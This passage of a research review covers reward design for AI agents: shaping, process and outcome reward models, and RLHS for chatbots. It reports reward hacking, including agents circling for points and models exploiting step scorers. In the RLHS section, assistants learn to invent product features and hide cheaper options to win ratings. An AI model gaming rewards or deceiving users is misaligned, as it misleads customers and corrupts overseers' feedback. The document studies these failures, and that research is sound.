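An index can still be useful if its errors are small enough. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares estimates from an index with revenue after 18 months. From the second month on, the two were statistically indistinguishable. Targeting policies that directly maximized revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo, so how the proxies were combined mattered. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), which covers 200 experiments at Netflix, concludes that running more tests,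 each of them shorter, can be worth the loss in reliability.

Short-term proxies can still require a long wait. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) applies an index to GAIN, a 1980s Californian job programme for welfare recipients. With a regression method that shrinks noisy coefficients, the index came closer to the true effect as the analysts added more kinds of measurement and went from 16 quarters of data to 32. Thirty-two quarters is eight years, and *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) reports that the dataset follows people for only nine.

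These studies mostly used an index to evaluate a handful of options. Training an agent against an index is a harder test, because the index is another model that the agent can exploit. The agent searches for whatever raises the prediction, including actions that never appeared in the old records, such as clickbait.

### Answers that a checker can verify

Language models that solve mathematics problems or write code get their outcome labels almost immediately. In the usual arrangement, described in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025), the model writes a complete answer and a checker returns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares each with the group's average, so it needs no value network. If one answer in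 four is correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer gets 0.75 and the others get −0.25. GRPO then divides these values by the group's standard deviation.

Every token in an answer gets the same credit. This is essentially Monte Carlo learning, and it has the same problem with assigning credit. A faulty derivation that happens to end in the right number gets the same reward as a sound one.

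The label doesn't always come from a known answer. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists hard-coded parsers and verifier models, but also methods that use no correct answer, such as a majority vote among the model's own answers. Such a vote is not really an outcome label, because nothing outside the model contributes to it. If most of the answers share a mistake, the answers with that mistake are rewarded.

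### Forecasts that the world resolves

Elections, court cases and company results also supply labels. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date and gave a probability p that the event would happen. Its reward was −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster maximizes its expected reward by reporting its actual estimate of the probability.

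Standard GRPO undermines this incentive. For example, an event might have a true probability of 0.9 and two sampled forecasts, 0.9 and 1.0. If the event happens, the forecast of 1.0 scores 0.01 better. If it doesn't, the forecast of 1.0 scores 0.19 worse. The forecast of 0.9 scores better on average because it does better rarely but by much more. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which in a group of two turns every difference into the same +1 and −1. The forecast of 1.0 then gets the +1 nine times out of ten, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

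The experiment shows the same pattern. With standard GRPO, 39.3 percent of forecasts fell below 10 percent or above 90 percent, many at exactly 0 or 100 percent. Without the division, the share was 7.9 percent, but some answers contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The researchers added penalties for both.

Their best model had a mean squared error (*Brier score*, where lower is better) of 0.190 on 1,265 later questions. The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's older o1 model 0.202 and the market's prices 0.151. Always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. The improvement is modest, especially since the 0.190 came from combining seven forecasts per question. A version trained on less data, without combining forecasts, scored 0.199, barely better than o1.

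A follow-up, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), trained the larger Qwen3-32B on 5,120 automatically generated questions about events that had already resolved. On 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211 without this training. Qwen3-32B's calibration error, the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.218 to 0.104. However, its Brier score before training was barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50 percent, and the comparison includes no human or market forecasts. Both papers' lead authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose system generates such training questions.

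A separate language model decided from later news whether each event had happened. It never saw the forecasts, so the forecaster couldn't earn reward by persuading it. But if the labelling model tends to record "no" when newspapers didn't cover an event, the forecaster can learn to predict news coverage instead of the event. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that pure reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the final verdict, led to reward hacking and incomplete reasoning, so its researchers first trained the model on examples of complete reasoning.

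Researchers training a forecasting model mostly don't have to wait for outcomes. A forecast doesn't change the event, so they can train on thousands of past events at once if they hide everything published after the forecast date. They can't use past data as freely to train a robot, because a robot's actions affect the outcome and its log doesn't show what would have happened if it had acted differently.

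## When does scoring each action as it happens serve the long-term goal?

An agent that gets a score for every action doesn't have to wait for an outcome, but the scores can together reward behaviour nobody wanted. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, taught a simulated agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalize it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The agent earned rewards on the part of each circle that took it towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

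Klassen's slides reproduce the problem with four positions on the way to a goal. Each move loses 1 point, the final move to the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 points for each earlier move in the right direction. If the positions A, B, C and D form a ring, the bicycle can go from D either to the goal or back to A. A lap of the ring then loses 4 points without the bonus but earns 9 − 4 = 5 points with it.

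Because the reward is faulty, an agent that looks further ahead behaves worse, since it is better at maximizing that reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, riding straight to the goal is worth about 78 points and circling forever about 14, so the agent goes to the goal. At γ = 0.99, the straight ride is worth 103 and circling 126, so the agent circles.

### Charging for lost progress

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that early attempts at shaping changed the best policy in unpredictable ways, until Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that leaves it alone. The designer first chooses a *potential function* Φ, which gives a number to every state, and then adds this bonus to the reward for each move from state s to state s′:

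F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains points when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses them when it moves back. In the ring, A, B, C and D have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the potential is 0 once the episode ends.

| Move | Task reward | Bonus for progress only | Potential-based bonus (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | −1 | +3 | +2.97 |
| B → C | −1 | +3 | +2.94 |
| C → D | −1 | +3 | +2.91 |
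| D → A | −1 | 0 | −9 |
| D → goal | +100 | 0 | −9 |

With the usual discounting, the potential-based bonuses add up to exactly 0, both for a full lap and for riding straight to the goal. That leaves only the original task's rewards, which make the straight ride worth about 94 points and circling forever worth −100.

The same thing happens with any potential function. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses are

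[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, as does every later pair, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term is 0 if the episode has ended, and shrinks towards 0 if the episode goes on forever (provided the potentials are bounded). The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gets the same amount from that start, so adding it doesn't change which policy is best.

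The 9-point deduction for reaching the goal is necessary for the cancellation, even though it looks perverse. If the wet-floor robot kept its potential at the end, it would earn points for falling close to the far door.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other added bonus can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment works. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that Evan Porteus had published the positive result in 1975, and that the converse depends on an assumption about which transitions the environment allows. (Robot engineers often want to change the best policy, for instance with penalties for jerky movement.)

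A poor potential can still slow learning, because a potential acts as a first guess at the value function. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potential added to its action values. In one grid world that Klassen describes, the agent loses 1 point per step and each move succeeds 80 percent of the time, so a square ten steps from the goal gets a potential of −10/0.8 = −12.5.

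*Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) suggests using the negative distance to the object as the potential for a robot arm. At γ = 0.99, an arm that stays 30 cm away gets 0.99 × (−30) + 30 = 0.3 points per step, even though it does nothing. With discounting, these points add up to 30 if the arm stays there forever. An arm that reaches the object also gets 30 from the potential, plus the reward for the task, so the arm gains nothing by waiting.

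### A score that already includes the future

Klassen remarks that the ideal potential is the optimal value function v\*, the return the agent can expect from each state if it acts as well as possible from there on. The shaped reward is then

r + γv\*(s′) − v\*(s)

The average of the first two terms over the possible next states is q\*(s, a), the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. So the average shaped reward is q\*(s, a) − v\*(s), the advantage under the best policy. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. An agent that always takes the action with the highest average shaped reward acts optimally even if it never looks more than one step ahead.

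At the fork in front of the wet floor, the best policy takes the detour, so v\* is 6. Stepping onto the wet tiles scores 1 − 6 = −5, and turning towards the detour scores 0. The robot can learn to take the detour without planning ahead or ever falling, because the score already accounts for the risk of a fall.

But anyone who can calculate v\* has already solved the task, so in practice the score has to be an estimate based on labelled outcomes, a model's predictions or a person's judgement.

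In the faulty simulator, v\* is 9.4, so the wet step scores 0 and the detour scores −3.4. An agent that uses only these scores crosses every time, however often it falls. Suppose instead that the engineers use the simulator's values only as a potential, and the agent keeps learning from real returns. Crossing then has an expected total of 1 − 9.4 = −8.4, and the detour has 6 − 9.4 = −3.4. The detour is still 5 points better, as it was without the potential, so the agent can learn to take it after enough falls. An agent that uses only the scores doesn't have to learn by falling, but it can't correct a bad score.

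### What people mean by a rating

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent in a boat-racing game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. It suggests that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have prevented this. A person watching can see that the boat isn't racing, even if its score keeps rising.

TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, trains an agent entirely on the ratings of a person who watches it and presses a key to approve or disapprove. The agent learns to predict the rating from the state and the action, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It doesn't add up future ratings, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer had already considered each action's consequences. People react a fraction of a second late, so TAMER spreads each rating over the agent's most recent actions. In Tetris,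 TAMER agents learned to play passably within a few games, although methods that learned from the game's score over thousands of games eventually cleared far more lines.

Knox and Stone later tested agents that do add up future ratings. Trainers tend to approve more often than they disapprove, so an agent that treats approval as ordinary reward can, like the bicycle, earn more by prolonging the task than by finishing it.

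People's ratings may be closer to advantages than to rewards. A reward function always gives the same behaviour the same number, whereas an advantage compares the behaviour with what the agent usually does. In 2017, James MacGlashan and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog. Some saw the dog improve from bad to middling behaviour, while others saw it decline from good to the same middling behaviour. People rated the middling behaviour higher when the dog had improved. The researchers then built an algorithm, COACH, that uses each rating as an estimate of the advantage.

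This also explains why trainers praise less as the agent gets better. When the agent already takes the best action every time, that action's advantage is 0. If the agent's learning rule assumes constant praise, it could treat the lack of praise as failure and undo what the agent has learned.

The evidence comes from simple tasks, though, where anyone can see what the dog should do next. The ratings accurately reflect an action's consequences only if the trainer can foresee them. The same condition applies to MONA, a later training method that relies on an overseer's approval of each action.

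### Scoring a chain of reasoning

A language model solving a mathematics problem takes many steps before it reaches an answer. A *process reward model* is a second network that scores each step, while an *outcome reward model* scores the finished answer. Researchers use these reward models to choose among several answers or to train the language model.

In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on outcomes alone with feedback on each step, using grade-school word problems. Both produced about the same number of correct answers, and outcome feedback required fewer labels. But to get correct reasoning as well, the researchers needed step labels or a reward model that imitated them. Their best system gave wrong answers 12.7 percent of the time, down from the previous best of 16.8 percent. Among solutions with the right answer, it cut the share with faulty reasoning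 from 14.0 to 3.4 percent. Reward models trained only on outcomes also agreed fairly well with the human step labels.

In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer difference on MATH, a set of competition problems. They collected about 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions. A model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. When one solution was chosen per problem, the process scorer's choice was correct for 78.2 percent of the problems, the outcome scorer's for 72.4 percent, and a majority vote's for 69.6 percent.

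The two scorers had trained on different solutions, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which both kinds of scorer learned from the same solutions, with labels from the large process scorer instead of humans. The scorer trained on step labels again did better. But they used the scores only to choose answers, not to train the model that wrote them. *ToolComp* (2025), which covers models that use software tools, similarly tests its scorers by having them pick the best of 30 attempts. A scorer can be less reliable when used to train a model than when choosing among fixed answers, because the model learns to write whatever scores well.

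Human labels are expensive. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a compliance assistant whose legal reasoning takes 12 steps. Process supervision requires an expert or another model to judge all 12, while outcome supervision needs only the final verdict.

Methods such as Math-Shepherd reduce this cost by deriving step scores from outcomes. Math-Shepherd has a model finish a partial solution several times and counts how many attempts reach the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed when they start just before a step, and two of eight succeed when they start just after it, the estimated chance of success has fallen from 0.75 to 0.25, and the drop is attributed to that step. This needs no separate simulator because a language model can resume exactly from any earlier point in its text, but a physical robot that has slipped on a wet floor can't return to the moment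 before it slipped.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that an agent can learn to prefer a worse solution if it treats the chance of success after each step as a reward and adds the rewards up. Suppose one solution takes a single step and always succeeds, while another takes three steps and succeeds 80 percent of the time, with all the risk in the last step. The short solution collects 1 point and the long one collects 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 on average, so the agent prefers the long one even though it is less reliable.

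Advantages avoid this problem. If the current policy chooses each solution half the time, the value at the start is 0.9. The short solution then earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The long one loses 0.1 on its first step, and its later steps contribute nothing on average. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy, even a poor one, works as a step reward as long as the agent maximizes the sum over the whole episode. The sum measures how much better the agent does than that policy, so the agent that maximizes it is the best possible one.

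Human step labels have a similar problem, because they usually record whether a step is valid rather than whether it helps. Restating the question, for example, is valid but brings the solution no closer. If each valid step earns 1 point, a correct 5-step solution earns 5 points, and the same solution with 15 restatements added earns 20. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step feedback can lead to overly long or unnecessary chains of reasoning unless other constraints prevent this.

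*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using the fraction of valid steps as a potential, and presents process reward models as a direct application of the guarantee by Ng and colleagues. But the guarantee holds only if the added reward is a difference in potential and the potential returns to 0 at the end. If the model instead keeps its partial credit, a careful style with 95 percent valid steps and 40 percent correct answers earns 0.95 + 0.40 = 1.35. A looser style with 50 percent valid steps and 60 percent correct answers earns 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10, although it is right more often.

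If the credit does return to 0, the bonuses add the same constant to the total reward of every answer to a question. Basic GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the constant cancels out and the shaping has no effect. Shaping can help only if the training algorithm credits each step with just the rewards that follow it.

### Do step labels beat outcome labels?

Jia and colleagues argue that, in theory, outcome labels are nearly as good as rewards for each step. They consider *offline* learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of finished episodes and can't collect more. The learner fits a reward function whose step rewards add up to each episode's recorded total, then trains on those step rewards as if someone had supplied them.

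A reward function could overrate one step by 5 points, underrate the next by 5, and still match every episode's total. But different episodes often pass through the same state, and comparing their totals can show which actions are better. Suppose a robot can reach a door in two ways, worth 2 or 5 points, and continue in two ways, worth 1 or 4. The four possible totals are 3, 6, 6 and 9. We can't tell from these how many points came before the door, but we can work out that the second way in and the second way on are each 3 points better, which is enough to choose the best route.

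The resulting error in any policy's value is at most a constant, times a logarithmic factor, times

H^(3/2) · √(C / n)

where H is the number of steps in an episode and n the number of episodes. C is the same kind of coverage constant as κ for world models. Jia and colleagues describe outcome supervision as no harder "up to polynomial factors in horizon", but those factors can be large. To keep the same guarantee for episodes ten times as long, the learner needs a thousand times as many of them.

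The result is also less informative about language models than it seems. When a model writes text, the state is everything it has written so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state, and the totals can't be compared as they were at the door. When discussing a method that trains on preferences, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then essentially becomes a ratio between the probabilities of whole texts. If a new policy makes each of 20 choices twice as likely as the old one did, that ratio is 2²⁰, or about a million.

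*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent that collects its own data can also learn almost as efficiently from outcomes as from step rewards, provided that some fixed distribution of data would cover everything its policies might do. But learning a reward function first and exploring afterwards can fail completely, because a wrong reward function may keep the agent from collecting the data that would correct it. The paper's algorithm therefore estimates rewards and values together, and uses optimistic estimates that still fit the data.

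Chen and colleagues also construct a family of problems in which learning from outcomes alone takes far more episodes than learning from step rewards, even though each episode has only two steps and the outcome is barely delayed. The reward depends on d unknown numbers. With step rewards, existing algorithms need a number of episodes that grows roughly with d², while any algorithm that sees only outcomes needs a number that grows exponentially with d.

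What the label contains matters too. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides an episode into m segments and gives feedback on each. When the feedback is the sum of the rewards in a segment, more segments hardly speed up learning. When it is a yes or no, the bounds on how much reward the agent loses while learning contain the factor

exp(H · r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step. If H · r_max is 20, this factor is about 22,000 for one verdict on the whole episode, 148 for two segments and 7 for five. Five verdicts already bring most of the benefit. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) studies a similar compromise, in which the learner gets a correctness label only at every k-th step.

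Since answer checkers usually return a yes or no, this result favours at least some intermediate labels for reasoning. In practice, the evidence is mixed. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports that process scorers have improved reasoning more than outcome scorers, especially in mathematics, though outcome scoring is simpler to set up. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) adds that step labels often reveal errors that the final answer hides. In support of outcome scoring, Jia and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that learned directly from outcomes. DeepSeek's report lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, partly because of reward hacking.

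The *Hitchhiker's Guide* nevertheless rates step rewards as harder to hack than outcome rewards. Both views can be right, because a good step scorer would catch the faulty derivations that an answer checker rewards, but the step scorer is usually a neural network with errors of its own. A checker that compares two numbers is much harder to exploit.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines outcome rewards with step scores. The outcome reward provides no training signal when the sampled answers to a question are all right or all wrong, because no answer differs from the group's average. This happens often. If a model is right 95 percent of the time, all the answers in a group of eight will be right about two thirds of the time. The step scores can still rank those answers. However, the researchers warn that a step scorer may rate a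 wrong solution highly if each line reads fluently, so they adjust the step scores for the outcome before adding them to the outcome reward. Even with this adjustment, when every answer in a group is wrong, training can still favour the one that reads most fluently.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, where errors are relatively clear. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) leaves open whether process supervision will work as well in medicine, law or biology. A mathematician can check a line of algebra without knowing how the proof ends, but a doctor who judges the first step of a treatment has to predict how the patient will respond.

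## Does showing evaluators simulated consequences improve their feedback?

Like the doctor, a person who rates a chatbot's advice at the end of a conversation has to predict how the advice will turn out. Much of the information they use to predict this comes from the chatbot, so it can get a higher rating either by giving better advice or by making bad advice sound promising.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that feedback based on expected outcomes can corrupt *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way to train assistants. In RLHF, people compare a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people's preferences reflect their expectations, training strengthens whatever raises those expectations. The assistant then invents or exaggerates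 a product's good points and omits its bad ones, which the researchers call *positive illusion*. Their alternative, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), simulates what happens after the user acts on the advice and only then asks for a rating.

### Foresight and hindsight values

The user's utility is the return from whatever the user does after the conversation. It depends on the state of the world, s, which includes facts the user can't see, such as a television's real resolution. Let z stand for everything the user knows and believes after the conversation, and let EU(s, z) be the utility to expect if the world is in state s and the user acts on z. Liang and colleagues then define two values that differ only in where s comes from:

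foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the user's beliefs, which depend on z

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from a world model's beliefs, which don't depend on z

The user's beliefs affect both values, because advice is supposed to change what people do. They also determine how well the user expects things to turn out, but this affects only the foresight value.

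For example, suppose a customer insists on a television with 8K resolution. Buying a television with 8K is worth 1 point, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The shop has one television whose listing doesn't give the resolution, and 10 percent of such televisions have 8K. If the chatbot explains this, the customer leaves without buying, which is worth 0. If the chatbot claims that the television has 8K and the customer is 95 percent convinced, the foresight value of buying is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but the real value is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. Foresight feedback therefore scores the false claim 0.90 points above the honest answer, while hindsight feedback from an accurate world model scores it 0.80 points below.

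This argument holds only if the simulated outcome does not depend on what the assistant said about it. If the world model's prompt includes the conversation, the model may simulate the delivery of an 8K television only because the chatbot said it was 8K. The researchers suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt.

Keeping the assistant's claims out of the simulated outcome is easy with a purchase, because the only input the world model needs is which product the customer bought. It's harder when someone follows the advice for months. Whether a patient finishes a course of tablets depends partly on what the assistant said about side effects, so the conversation has to be an input to the simulation of the patient's decisions, but it should not be an input to the simulation of the tablets' effects. If one language model simulates both, the assistant's claims can easily influence the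 tablets' simulated effects.

### The training loop

For shopping advice, the loop works like this:

1. The assistant, which has the product listings, advises a simulated customer who can't see the products' features and sometimes can't see the prices.
2. The customer buys one of three products or leaves without buying.
3. The world model simulates the outcome, for instance that the new television turns out not to have 8K.
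4. The customer also visits a second store with its own chatbot, then picks the store with the better service.
5. The preferred and rejected conversations become training data.

Researchers can train the assistant on these comparisons with PPO or *direct preference optimization* (DPO). With PPO, they first fit a reward model that scores each conversation. The larger the difference between two scores, the more likely the higher-scoring conversation is to be preferred (a 2-point lead means a probability of about 88 percent). The assistant then generates new conversations and learns from their scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. DPO skips the reward model and trains the assistant to make the preferred conversation more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than under the original model.

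Liang and colleagues trained two small assistants, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, chose between the stores and served as the world model. The researchers trained each assistant on 10,000 comparisons, validated it on another 1,000 and tested it on 1,200 further scenarios. The baseline skipped step 3, so the customer picked a store before learning how the purchase turned out. The researchers call this baseline RLHF, but its feedback also came from Llama-3.1-70B, so neither method used human ratings in training.

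They also built settings for restaurant recommendations and online course advice with the same structure. Each product, restaurant or course has eight attributes, such as the freshness of the fish or access to a mentor, and its description can confirm, deny or omit each one. In the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Liang and colleagues report that RLHS improved on RLHF in all three settings. The results below are from the shopping setting.

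*True utility* is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the product lacks the required feature and 1 if it has the feature. For customers who also want a low price, the utility of a suitable product is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $950 when a suitable product was available for $770 therefore has a utility of 0.81.

### What the assistants learned to tell customers

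The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction ratings rescaled from −1 to 1. With *partial hindsight*, the customer learns only part of the outcome, such as whether the purchased product has the required feature. With *oracle hindsight*, the customer learns all of it.

| Training | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
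| PPO, oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO, oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |

After PPO with immediate feedback, the ratings were almost perfect, but the customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. The lowest possible score for a purchase is −1, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71 percent of the simulated customers bought a product without the feature they had called essential.

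In one scenario, a customer wanted 8K resolution, but all three televisions had 4K. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them had 8K, and the customer bought the cheaper one for $1,021. The assistant trained with partial hindsight replied that none had 8K, and the customer left.

With immediate feedback, PPO did significantly worse than DPO, probably because PPO keeps generating and scoring new conversations, so it has more chances to find claims that raise the score. With partial hindsight, the two algorithms reached the same true utility.

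Evaluators with partial hindsight can still miss information that the assistant hid. Liang and colleagues describe a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant described the $950 one as the only suitable choice. The customer bought it, and its racks were adjustable. A customer who learns only about the purchased dishwasher has no reason to complain, so the feedback doesn't penalize the assistant for leaving out the cheaper one.

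### Two hundred shoppers

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 people recruited online, with ten people per version in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about the feature or the price before deciding whether to buy. They then rated the service. Buyers found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

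| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants' immediate ratings are practically the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the RLHS assistant. People who gave the RLHS assistant higher immediate ratings also tended to have made better purchases, but the researchers found no significant correlation between ratings and purchase quality for the RLHF assistant. They also report that the rate of false statements across the ten scenarios fell from 80 percent to zero.

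This is the strongest evidence for RLHS, because people made the decisions and the second rating came after the scenario's actual outcome. The reported p-value for the difference in true utility, 4 × 10⁻⁸, is too small. It matches a test that treats all 200 participants as independent, but participants in the same scenario saw the same prewritten chatbot answers. RLHS did better in most scenarios, so one odd product is unlikely to explain the result. But ten scenarios is a small sample of what an assistant might say, and the participants weren't spending their own money on something they wanted.

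The study also had no group that used the original Llama-3-8B, so it can't show how much of the difference came from RLHS making the assistant better and how much from RLHF making it worse.

### Effects outside the shop

Tests on other tasks do include the original model. On HaluEval, a benchmark that asks whether a given text contains invented information, Liang and colleagues report these accuracies:

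| Task | Original Llama-3-8B | After RLHF | After RLHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Dialogue | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

In question answering and summaries, most of the gap between RLHS and RLHF arose because RLHF made the model worse. RLHS improved on the original model by only one to four percentage points. Similarly, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit false answers, RLHS training raised accuracy above the original model's, while RLHF training lowered it.

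The researchers also used TrustLLM, a collection of trustworthiness tests. In one of them, the model judges whether particular uses of personal data are acceptable, such as a search site collecting social security numbers to rank its results. The score is a correlation, so higher is better. Llama-3-8B scored 0.615 originally, 0.603 after RLHF and 0.664 after RLHS, while the older GPT-4 scored 0.634. It's surprising that training on shopping conversations affected judgements about privacy at all, but the differences are small, and one test is weak evidence that RLHS makes a model more trustworthy in general.

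### If the world model is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that RLHS can work with an inaccurate world model because the model's errors don't depend on what the assistant says, so the assistant has no incentive to manipulate them. To test this, they replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B, which simulates outcomes less accurately. After PPO, true utility was 0.12 with the smaller world model, 0.18 with the larger one, and −0.71 with immediate feedback.

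But an assistant can exploit an error it didn't cause. Suppose the world model gives the unlisted television a 60 percent chance of having 8K when the real chance is 10 percent. A simulated purchase is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, more than the 0 for leaving, so training favours conversations that end in a purchase. Praising the simulated television doesn't make it any better, but the assistant can still learn to talk people into buying it, and a false claim about the resolution is an effective way to do that.

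As with the wet floor, the error matters only if it crosses a threshold, here 50 percent. With several products to recommend, an error can also change the ranking, and the assistant learns to steer customers towards whichever product the world model overrates most. This is also model exploitation, but the customer takes the action.

Using the assistant's own model to simulate consequences makes the assistant and the simulator more likely to share mistakes. If that model overrates a herbal sleeping remedy, it may both recommend the remedy and simulate customers who sleep well after taking it. RLHS removes the reward for statements that conflict with the world model, so it works better against deception than against errors caused by ignorance.

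It isn't clear how much error the main experiments contained. In the January 2025 version, Liang and colleagues wrote that after the purchase "the system provides ground truth information about the outcome", although their introduction already described an AI world model. In the later version, the world model simulates the outcome, but the results for immediate feedback and partial hindsight are the same. If the outcomes came from the product listings, those results show the benefit of accurate hindsight, and the test with the smaller world model is the main evidence about inaccurate hindsight.

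Shopping is also an easy case. When a listing gives the resolution, a program could check the chatbot's claims against the listing and penalize false ones without simulating customers. RLHS would be more useful for advice about a career or a medical treatment, which has no such listing, but nobody can simulate those outcomes nearly as reliably.

The distance to the outcome matters too. Liang and colleagues prove that if evaluators see N steps of consequences, the resulting comparison between two assistants is off by at most

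γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, showing evaluators 50 steps brings the bound below 0.1. At γ = 0.99, it takes about 760 steps. The bound covers only the consequences that evaluators don't see. It doesn't account for errors in the simulated steps they are shown, and those errors can compound over a simulation that long.

### If the simulated customer is wrong

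RLHS also needs simulated people who decide and judge as real people would. To check this, Liang and colleagues had 30 people evaluate each of ten training scenarios. The 70-billion-parameter model's choice of store matched the majority's in all ten, and its decisions about what to buy matched people's 95 percent of the time. That's encouraging, but a simulator that agrees with the majority only 75 percent of the time would have about a 6 percent chance of matching it in all ten scenarios.

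Several studies from 2026 suggest that simulators imitate people less well in harder cases. *TellOnce* (2026) compared simulated corrections of coding assistants with real ones from five AI researchers. Where a researcher had made a correction, the simulator recovered the preference behind it about two thirds of the time. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) asked language models to play students with a particular misconception. The models responded in much the same way whether or not the feedback addressed that misconception, and tended to drop the false belief and solve the problem again. Simulated customers that drop false beliefs this readily might see through a claim that would fool a real customer, and training would then do less to discourage such claims.

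Simulating months of someone's life is even harder. *E2SIM* (2026) reports that language models lose continuity even when they have the full history and instructions to avoid earlier errors. Its simulator tracks the state of the shared world and keeps a separate record of what each simulated person knows. RLHS would need a similar separation to keep the assistant's claims out of the simulated outcomes.

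User simulators can also learn from records of real people. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) uses the term "hindsight feedback" for a method that compares a simulated conversation with the real one and then revises the description of the user. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tests simulators against users' actual reactions in 4,000 recorded conversations. Both could make the simulated customer more realistic, but conversation records usually don't include what happened afterwards.

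### Real outcomes instead of simulated ones

Simulation may be unnecessary when consequences arrive quickly. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) describes a method for software agents in which a "hindsight teacher" reassesses each recorded action after seeing its actual result. The agent then trains to match the teacher's probabilities for the words in the action, but without seeing the result, since it won't have the result when it acts. The results are real, so they contain no simulation error, but the agent has to take the action first. That is acceptable when the action makes a program fail a test, but much less so when it gives someone bad medical advice.

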